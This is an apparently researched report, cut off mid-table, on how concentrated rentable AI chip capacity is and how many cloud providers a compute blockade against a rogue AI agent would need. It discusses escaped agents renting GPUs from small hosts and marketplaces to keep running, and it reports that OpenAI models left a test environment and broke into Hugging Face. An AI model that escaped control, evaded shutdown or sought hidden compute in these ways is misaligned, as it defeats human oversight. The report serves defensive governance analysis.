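# How concentrated rentable GPU capacity is, and how many providers a compute blockade would need

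## What a compute blockade is and who rents out AI chips

A compute blockade is a coordinated refusal by the firms that rent out AI chips to serve a rogue AI agent or anyone acting for it. An AI agent needs hardware to run on, and much of the world's AI hardware is in data centres whose operators rent it out over the internet and decide who may use it. If all of them turned the same customer away, that customer would have to get chips another way. Whether this could work depends on how many such firms there are, how large each one is, where they operate, and how much capacity would still be available if some of them didn't take part.

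### Why an AI agent would rent chips

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To produce each word of output, a computer must do billions of multiplications on those numbers. Doing that at a useful speed usually takes an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). An AI agent is a model with access to tools that repeatedly reads the state of a task, takes an action and reads the result. Each repetition uses accelerator time, so the agent stops if it loses access to accelerators, although a copy of the weights may survive on a disk and be used to restart it elsewhere.

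Models vary a great deal in how much hardware they need to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download, runs on two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Two smaller downloadable models each run on a single older A100 for $1–2 an hour. The most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more chips.

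A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower term, "loss of control", which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The report said that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Observers quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called this the first real-world case of loss of control.

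An agent that had left its developer's servers would need other machines. It could break into them, get someone to buy them, or rent them. Renting is simpler in that it takes an account and a means of payment, and nobody has to deliver or house hardware. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes autonomous replication as a combination of earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing copies and adapting to obstacles, and concludes that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can do all this reliably. That conclusion assumes the agent can always find another server, which a compute blockade is meant to make difficult.

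*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three classes of emergency response. The middle class, between isolating single systems and shutting down power grids, includes "compute infrastructure denial" and the closure of whole cloud regions, which would cut off every customer in them. A compute blockade is milder because it cuts off only one customer. Gruetzemacher cautions that responses in this class work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated system may have spread to consumer devices. A blockade would probably work best during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a system has escaped but still relies on identifiable computers.

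### The rental chain

Several firms stand between the chip factory and the person using the chip. A data centre in Denton, Texas, is an example that involves most of them. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), an entry in the research organisation's directory of AI data centres, puts the site's computing power at 253,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit precision, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight bits. The unit is used to add up the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUv7 chip performs 8-bit operations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

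The Denton data centre uses Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, a cloud firm that specialises in GPUs, owns the chips, and Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, is the builder and landlord, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). CoreWeave had planned to buy Core Scientific, but The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact* reports that the deal collapsed, and the two remain separate companies. CoreWeave also runs the cloud service through which the customer, probably OpenAI, uses the chips.

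Denton has no known reseller, but CoreWeave's capacity elsewhere is sold through one. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) described an arrangement in which CoreWeave supplies capacity to Google's cloud business, which resells it to OpenAI. Microsoft does something similar with capacity it rents from smaller clouds.

The power to refuse service differs a good deal along this chain:

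- Nvidia can decline to sell more chips to CoreWeave, but that does nothing about the chips already in Denton.
- Core Scientific can, physically, cut the power. It would then take down every customer in the hall, and a landlord has little means of knowing which of them is the problem.
- CoreWeave can close a single account and leave its neighbours running. As owner and operator it holds the most precise switch in the chain.
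- A reseller can also close a single account. The operator behind it may see only the reseller's name on the bill, so it would depend on the reseller to identify the customer.
- The customer can shut down its own machines, which helps if an agent has taken over part of an honest customer's account and is useless if the customer is a front for the agent.

A blockade therefore has to work mainly through cloud operators and resellers. Debt can make it harder for them to refuse their largest customers. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave pays for most of its infrastructure with debt supported by its customers' long contracts, so its lenders would have an interest in any refusal that broke one of those contracts. Closing a small account that pays by the hour would cost a provider almost nothing.

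### Providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) is an early proposal for governing AI through the firms in the middle of this chain. It argues that compute providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering law and airlines do in aviation security. It gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models from theft. As record keepers, they retain data on who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some features of what customers are running. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access. One example of enforcement is disabling an AI system whose activity is uncontrollable, such as one that behaves like a computer worm, which is very close to what each member of a blockade would do.

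Heim and colleagues base their case partly on what providers already know. A cloud operator has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. They thought this was probably enough to distinguish training a large model from inference (running a finished one) and to measure how much computing power a customer had used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the operator could not tell which model was running or what it was doing. It could therefore close an account that someone else had identified as a rogue agent's, but might well fail to identify the account itself. Checking customers' identities, as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, would make such accounts easier to identify.

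The other argument for a blockade is that there are few providers to deal with. Heim and colleagues noted that far fewer firms have enough capacity for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, than there are banks. That claim was reasonable for their scheme, which was meant for customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and deliberately left out small users. A rogue agent renting two H100s would be one of those small users, and it could rent from many firms that no frontier developer would consider. They also warned that AI activity would migrate to laxer jurisdictions unless many countries adopted the scheme. This would be a bigger problem for a blockade, because a small workload is easier to move than a large one.

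### The firms that rent out accelerators

The largest providers are the hyperscalers, technology firms that build their own data centres around the world. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, is the standard example. In Epoch AI's figures, the hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own most of the world's AI computing power. Not all of these chips are for rent. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI.

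China has large cloud providers of its own. GMT Eight's *Alibaba widens lead in China's AI cloud* (2025) put Alibaba Cloud at roughly 36% of the country's market for AI cloud services, ahead of ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Huawei Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu. Heim and colleagues counted Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as hyperscalers, while Epoch AI puts Chinese buyers in a separate category. For a blockade, the classification matters less than the fact that these firms answer to a different government. Some also expand abroad. Tencent plans a new data-centre zone in Frankfurt, according to Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter as AI demand broadens*. The same article attributes a quarter of China's cloud revenue in late 2025 to sales through partners, so resellers are common there too.

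The next largest providers are the neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, operated 43 data centres in six countries with more than 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, up from 10 data centres and about 70 megawatts two years earlier. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also neoclouds, and Epoch AI believes there are at least dozens more. Some neoclouds overlap with sovereign AI clouds, which are computing capacity built in a country with its government's backing to serve national aims.

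A GPU marketplace rents out machines that belong to many separate owners. The best-known example is Vast.ai. Its page for owners, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, explains that an owner registers the hardware, installs a small program, and sets a price and the hours of availability. Customers then find the machine on the platform and pay through it. Vast.ai listed 109 clusters of GPUs in October 2024, some in data centres and some in their owners' garages, according to *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024). In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complained that the platform shows renters which country a machine is in but does not name the provider.

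Vast.ai could help a blockade with a single decision, by cutting off a customer's access to every machine on its platform, including the ones in garages. But the machines' owners could undermine the blockade by listing them on another platform or renting them out directly, and an outsider would struggle to identify those owners.

Those owners are small hosts, a term that also covers regional providers and resellers with few GPUs. The line between a small host and a neocloud is blurry, so any count of neoclouds depends on where the person counting draws it. Denvr Dataworks, a regional provider, could count as either. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* includes it among its neocloud case studies alongside CoreWeave, a much larger firm.

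### Three measures of capacity

Installed capacity means all AI chips in existence, whoever uses them. Rentable capacity is the part that operators offer to outside customers, including chips already under contract. Available capacity is what a new customer could rent now.

Rentable capacity and available capacity can differ greatly. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025, those contracts averaged about five years. All of that capacity is rentable, but hardly any of it is available. Even chips without a customer may have a buyer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that Nvidia must buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused, under an agreement that runs through 2032. However, CoreWeave also sells some capacity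 by the hour.

Coverage is the share of rentable capacity that a blockade actually denies to the agent, and residual capacity is the rentable capacity that it does not deny. To see why the choice of measure matters, suppose that in an invented world with 1,000 H100e, the hyperscaler and the neocloud join a blockade and the small hosts do not.

| Owner (invented figures, in H100e) | Installed | Rentable | Available |
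|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler (joins) | 600 | 300 | 10 |
| Neocloud (joins) | 150 | 150 | 10 |
| Small hosts (stay out) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Firm with no cloud business | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **500** | **50** |
| **Share held by the firms that join** | **75%** | **90%** | **40%** |

The providers in the blockade hold 75% of installed capacity, 90% of rentable capacity and 40% of available capacity. The blockade's coverage, as defined above, is therefore 90%. The residual capacity is 50 H100e, of which 30 are free today. If those 30 were H100s in suitable pairs, they could run fifteen copies of the two-GPU model described earlier.

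Coverage uses rentable capacity because a blockade must both keep the agent from becoming a new customer and remove it from any capacity it already rents, perhaps under a contract in someone else's name. Available capacity matters only for keeping the agent out as a new customer. It is still the better guide to where an agent would go after an eviction. In the invented world, the agent would go to the small hosts because, under the table's assumptions, the big providers have sold nearly all their capacity and the small ones have not.

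## Who owns the chips: estimates from sales figures

There is no public register of who owns the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI uses the revenue that chip makers publish every quarter to estimate how many chips exist and which companies hold them. These estimates cover installed capacity, so they give only an upper limit on how many of its own chips a company rents out.

### From revenue to chips

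In an early estimate, Epoch AI took Nvidia's data-centre revenue from the start of 2022 to mid-2024 and subtracted the 15–20% that came from networking equipment, which left about $90 billion for AI chips. It assumed that all the chips sold in 2022 were A100s, at $10,000–15,000 each, and that all later ones were H100s, at $20,000–40,000. It then divided revenue by price to get the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s.

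Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip sales describes the current version, which uses finer data at each step. Nvidia separately reports its revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the spring of 2025. Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices, such as $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 bought in 2024.

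Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, a fairly small error for a method without access to Nvidia's order books.

Other chip makers disclose less. Google doesn't publish the number of TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that oversees TPU production, and divides by a price per chip worked out from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on one disclosure by Amazon and on the size of the largest Trainium sites. For Huawei, it uses analysts' estimates. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures.

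The last step converts chips to H100e, which makes a big difference. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s, while Google received about 416,000 of its small TPU v5e chips, which amounted to only 83,000 H100e.

These estimates add up to about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Not all of those chips were running. A chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder, and the servers must then be shipped to a data centre and installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if this takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The delay affects each company's share less than the total, unless small firms take much longer than large ones to install their chips.

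### From chips to owners

The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easy to assign to owners. Up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them.

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership lists these statements. For the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in approximately 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" brought in slightly over 50%, and its chief financial officer explained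 that this meant the top five, so Meta was now included. Since the second figure is nearly the same as the first but covers one more company, the largest buyers' share fell noticeably between the two quarters.

To divide the total among the companies, Epoch AI starts with estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. The averages of these estimates are 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together account for 37%. If their combined share were the same in 2025, Oracle would have had to account for the other 13 points of the 50% that Nvidia attributed to large clouds.

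Oracle almost certainly didn't buy that much. It would have had to spend more than Meta on Nvidia products, but its total capital spending was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, compared with Meta's $72 billion in 2025. Omdia's chip counts also imply that Oracle's share was only about 5% in 2024. Epoch AI therefore puts Oracle at 7–8% for 2025. This is slightly more than Oracle's capital spending alone would suggest, because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment. Epoch AI makes up most of the remaining gap by raising its estimates for Amazon and Google.

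Meta's share isn't part of that sum, so Epoch AI adjusts it using other evidence. Meta buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on AI. A share of about 13% gives a more believable trend.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 | Main reason for the 2025 figure |
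|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | Its capital spending fits a stable share |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | Its capital spending grew quickly |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | Large clouds must reach about 50% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | Large clouds must reach about 50% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | Its capital spending was about half of Meta's |

With these rounded figures, the four cloud firms' shares add up to 46–47%, still slightly below the figure Nvidia stated, and all five firms' shares add up to about 60%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Epoch AI scales every share down so that the total is 53%.

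Nvidia's statements determine the hyperscalers' combined share much more precisely than each company's share. If Amazon had really bought 12% and Google 6%, the total would be the same and would fit Nvidia's statements equally well. The difference matters for comparing Amazon with Google, but hardly at all for a blockade that includes both. A more important assumption is that Nvidia's percentages include chips that hyperscalers buy through server makers such as Dell. If they covered only direct purchases, the hyperscalers' real share would be higher.

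The estimates also need a small correction for price, because hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less than neoclouds for the same servers. If buyers with a fraction *h* of the market get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* at 10%, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for CoreWeave on the company's own figures. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power in 2024, or about 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it published its power capacity but not its GPU count, so Epoch AI estimated the count from that capacity, allowing for the higher power consumption of newer chips. The result is about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including some chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the running chips by typical rental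 prices and got about $4.9 billion of revenue for the year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### How the ranges arise

Prices, product mix and customer shares are all uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each input from its likely range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the headline estimate, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, covering the middle 90% of results. For Google's TPUs, the estimate is almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

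The estimated ranges for two companies can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company owns more chips. If a simulation run uses a low price for Nvidia's chips, the estimates for all Nvidia customers rise together, and the ranking may stay the same. For the same reason, a company's share of the world's chips is often more certain than its number of chips.

The sampling covers only the uncertainties the modellers thought to include. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the data, and Epoch AI found one soon after publishing its first ownership figures.

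### What the estimates show

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter, mostly because of its TPUs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the four largest hyperscalers.

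The table below combines these figures with a world total of 20 million H100e. The last row is the total minus the other rows, so it is the least certain.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
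| Everyone else | about 3.3 | about 17% |

An Epoch AI newsletter gives a lower share for the hyperscalers, about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The difference probably comes from the mistake mentioned above. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted twice because Epoch AI had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until a correction on 15 April 2026. A total that is 5% too large turns 71% into 68% and 63% into 60%, which fits the newsletter's figures well. The mistake doesn't fully explain the difference, because the announcement on 6 April, before the correction, already gave "over 70%". The 71% on the data page is the better figure to use.

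The starting figure of 63% is less reliable than the 71% because Epoch AI's records omit some older hyperscaler chips. The records for Google begin around the start of 2023, and those for Amazon's own chips begin in 2024. The true rise may therefore have been smaller.

The capacity outside the five hyperscalers that own the most chips grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, even though their share of the total rose. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 2.5 million H100e by the first quarter of 2024, and the 37% that the hyperscalers didn't own was about 0.9 million. By the end of 2025 the share they didn't own had fallen to 29%, but the total had grown to 20 million H100e, so that share was 5.8 million, roughly six times as much. This growth makes a blockade harder, because a rogue agent needs a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of the world's stock they represent.

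### Changes during 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published share covered sales only through the fourth quarter of 2025. That is a long gap because the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That equals a tenth of all the computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

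The hyperscalers' combined share has probably stopped rising. Nvidia's chief financial officer said in August 2026 that about half of its data-centre business came from other customers (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, 2026). If Nvidia supplies 60% of new computing power, close to its share of the existing stock, the hyperscalers would get half of that, or 30% of the total. Even if they also took all the other makers' chips, they would get only 70% of new computing power, slightly less than the share they already had.

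In reality, they don't take all the other chips. Huawei sells almost entirely to Chinese customers, and Google is no longer the only owner of TPUs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ordered $21 billion worth of them, and Epoch AI expected it to own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026. By September, Broadcom's chief executive was describing growing shipments for Anthropic alongside those for Google, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The estimate would be too low if TPUs and Trainium chips now made up a much larger share of world production. That is possible, because TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters.

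### The "Other" and "China" categories

Most of the providers that would be hard to organise into a blockade are in the category Epoch AI calls "Other". Epoch has no full breakdown of this group but believes that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in it. The group also includes government laboratories that bought AMD chips for scientific computing, and companies that use their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

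The category also includes most sovereign AI clouds. Nvidia attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies usually own these projects, but neither Nvidia's figure nor Epoch AI's shows how many companies are involved.

Limited evidence suggests that ownership in this group is very spread out. CoreWeave, which Epoch AI counts separately, has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to computing power, those 15 firms together hold less than 0.85 million H100e, and persuading all of them to join a blockade would add at most about 4% of the world's chips. About 2.4 million H100e would remain with smaller neoclouds, neoclouds in other regions and organisations that aren't clouds. Some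 of these chips may have been smuggled. The estimate is rough, and CoreWeave had an obvious interest in quoting it, but it gives little reason to expect a handful of extra firms to close the gap.

The "China" category treats all Chinese companies as one owner. Epoch AI leaves the division among Alibaba, Tencent and others for later work, so the category can't show how many Chinese firms a blockade would need. The category includes Huawei's Ascend chips and the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules. It counts chips by their owner's nationality, not their location, so chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle outside China count as Oracle's.

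China's share has fallen while its capacity has grown. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100e in early 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry. The Times drew partly on Epoch AI's work. China's share of the world totals above therefore fell from about 10% to just under 6%. That would account for roughly half of the hyperscalers' gain in share over the same period, with the rest coming from everyone else, including the neoclouds.

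### Owners, operators and users

The hyperscalers' 71% includes all of Meta's 2.3 million H100e and the chips the cloud firms keep for their own use, so the five firms' share of rentable capacity could be quite different.

Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, but Epoch AI counts all of its chips as xAI's. This is often more useful for a blockade because it identifies the operator rather than its investors.

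New financing arrangements will make such choices harder. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June 2026. Epoch AI links the Anthropic deal to a data centre that Fluidstack is developing, and describes the ownership as complicated. Anyone trying to cut off a particular user of that site would first have to find out which of these companies controls access.

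The H100e is a less reliable measure of the hardware available to a rogue agent. It measures the maximum speed of a chip's arithmetic, which usually limits training. Running a finished model can depend more on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory, and Epoch AI warns that the conversions are less accurate for running models. Using a newer index designed for that purpose, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Growth in H100e may therefore understate how quickly the supply of hardware for agents is expanding.

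Measuring in H100e also understates how important owners of older chips might be to an agent. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, so a small host with 1,000 of them would add only about 300 H100e to the world total. Yet a single A100 can run some of the downloadable models described earlier, so that host could run 1,000 copies.

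## How much of it is for rent: evidence from company disclosures

Few companies publish how many of their AI chips they rent out, but some disclose related figures, such as the fraction of their computing power that goes to cloud customers or the amount of electricity their data centres use. From these figures, we can estimate how many of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 are unavailable to outside customers. Subtracting those leaves roughly half, though the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 60% because some of the largest owners disclose very little.

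### Chips that owners keep for themselves

Meta's 2.3 million H100e are the easiest to exclude from rentable capacity because Meta had rented out none of its computing power as of May 2026. Other companies were asking to buy some almost every week, but Meta expected to use all of it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that month that a cloud business was "definitely on the table" if Meta built more capacity than it needed, according to webhosting.today's *Mark Zuckerberg just put every VPS provider on notice* (2026).

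Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) reported in July that Meta was considering selling "raw" computing power, and CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% that day. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* describes two options, selling access to AI models that run on Meta's machines or renting out the machines themselves. Only the second would add to rentable capacity, because a customer who pays for a model's answers can't load a different model onto the chips. eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* noted that businesses still had no Meta product to compare with other clouds.

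Google rents out some of its chips. Its chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Half of Google's 5.0 million H100e is 2.5 million. However, Google Cloud uses some of these chips to run Gemini models for business customers, who can't put their own software on them. Epoch AI estimates this use at 35% of the cloud half, with a range of 20% to 61%. That leaves about 1.6 million H100e for rent. Combining Epoch AI's range with a cloud share of 45% to 55% gives between 0.9 and 2.2 million. Google didn't specify whether "half" referred to electricity, money or computing power, so even this range may be too narrow.

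Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own another 6.9 million H100e and have published no similar split. Epoch AI says Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to provide cloud computing. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, but these seem less advanced than Google's or Meta's and presumably use less computing power. Hosted models may reduce the capacity left to rent by more than these laboratories do. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this could use up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e. The three firms probably rent out more than half of their chips, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

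The amount for rent is even harder to estimate for Chinese companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all run large AI products as well as clouds, and Epoch AI's figures combine everything they own, so any estimate of how much they rent out is a guess.

Companies and laboratories also build private clusters for their own work. Tesla has one, and so do several American government laboratories. The largest at the end of 2025 belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had about 0.55 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. Some of those chips were available to rent a few months later.

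### From private cluster to cloud provider: SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI and renamed the laboratory SpaceXAI. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. A second contract gives Google 110,000 GPUs, probably also equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. The Google contract runs until June 2029, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which would rent about 45,000 H100e at Google's rate.

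Together these come to at least 0.6 million H100e, more than 40% of the 1.4 million that Epoch AI estimates SpaceX had in mid-2026. In about half a year, SpaceX went from renting out nothing to being one of the largest providers. A blockade would need its cooperation, but as far as is known SpaceX rents out very large blocks to a few customers, so an agent looking for two GPUs couldn't just open an account there.

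### CoreWeave's fleet and contracts

CoreWeave publishes far more than any other neocloud. Its *2Q26 Results* (2026) show that its active power grew from 10 megawatts in 2022 to 360 megawatts in 2024 and 1.5 gigawatts in mid-2026, when it had 51 data centres. EconoTimes reports that active power had passed 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.6 gigawatts in total by then, most of which was not yet in use.

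CoreWeave's added power capacity can be used to estimate how many chips it added. Epoch AI estimates that each Nvidia GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of surrounding equipment, and counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. CoreWeave added roughly 850 megawatts in the first nine months of 2026. If it used all of this for GB200s or similar chips, it added about 1 million H100e to the 0.85 million it already had. That would have slightly more than doubled its fleet, which is about as much as the world's stock would have grown in that time if it continued to triple each year. CoreWeave's share has therefore probably not changed much.

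Very little of CoreWeave's capacity is open to a new customer. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) attributed 98% of its revenue to customers with committed contracts. If the other 2% of revenue came from 2% of its fleet at the end of 2025, that would be about 17,000 H100e. This is only a rough guide to what customers rent on demand, because short rentals often cost more per hour and so may use less than 2% of the chips. It also leaves out idle machines, which earn no revenue. There can't have been many of those by August, when CoreWeave's management said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out".

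Two customers accounted for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter. The filing doesn't name them, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Microsoft paid 45% and OpenAI 20%. At the end of March, CoreWeave's customers had committed to buy a further $98.8 billion of services, with 36% due in the next two years, 39% in the two years after that and the rest by the end of the seventh year. The company's revenue backlog, a slightly broader measure, was about $132.5 billion in September, ten times the revenue CoreWeave expects for all of 2026.

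CoreWeave will probably commit much of its future capacity to customers before it has the chips. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that yields on some of the company's bonds had passed 16%, making it expensive to borrow without a customer's commitment. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said most of the money it needs in 2027 would come from customer prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. The finance chief planned to tie new debt to a set of contracts.

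### The other neoclouds

Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale are much harder to measure, but one of Nebius's contracts gives a sense of its scale. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay Nebius $3 billion over five years, or $0.6 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for Meta's cloud contracts, this would pay for about 51,000 H100e running continuously. Nebius has other customers, so this is only part of its fleet. Meta's total commitments to neoclouds have since reached roughly $48 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

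Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neoclouds' total revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion that year, about a fifth of the total. If the other neoclouds earned as much per chip as CoreWeave did, they would have owned about 3.3 million H100e.

That can't be right, because it would use up the whole "everyone else" category in the earlier ownership table, which also has to include Tesla, government laboratories and other organisations that aren't clouds. Synergy's total probably includes money that customers pay for other things. Its definition covers AI platforms and data-centre space, and its list of leading neoclouds includes Core Scientific, CoreWeave's landlord in Denton.

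Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the outside estimate CoreWeave has quoted, which implies that the next 15 American and European neoclouds together have less than 0.85 million H100e. Some of the missing revenue could come from Asia or the Middle East, or from hundreds of smaller firms, but CoreWeave's competitors may also be bigger than that estimate implies. The calculation below allows them up to 1.5 million H100e.

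### What AI developers have already taken

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so nearly all of their computing power comes out of rentable capacity. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Million H100e in use | 90% range | Main source of chips |
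|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
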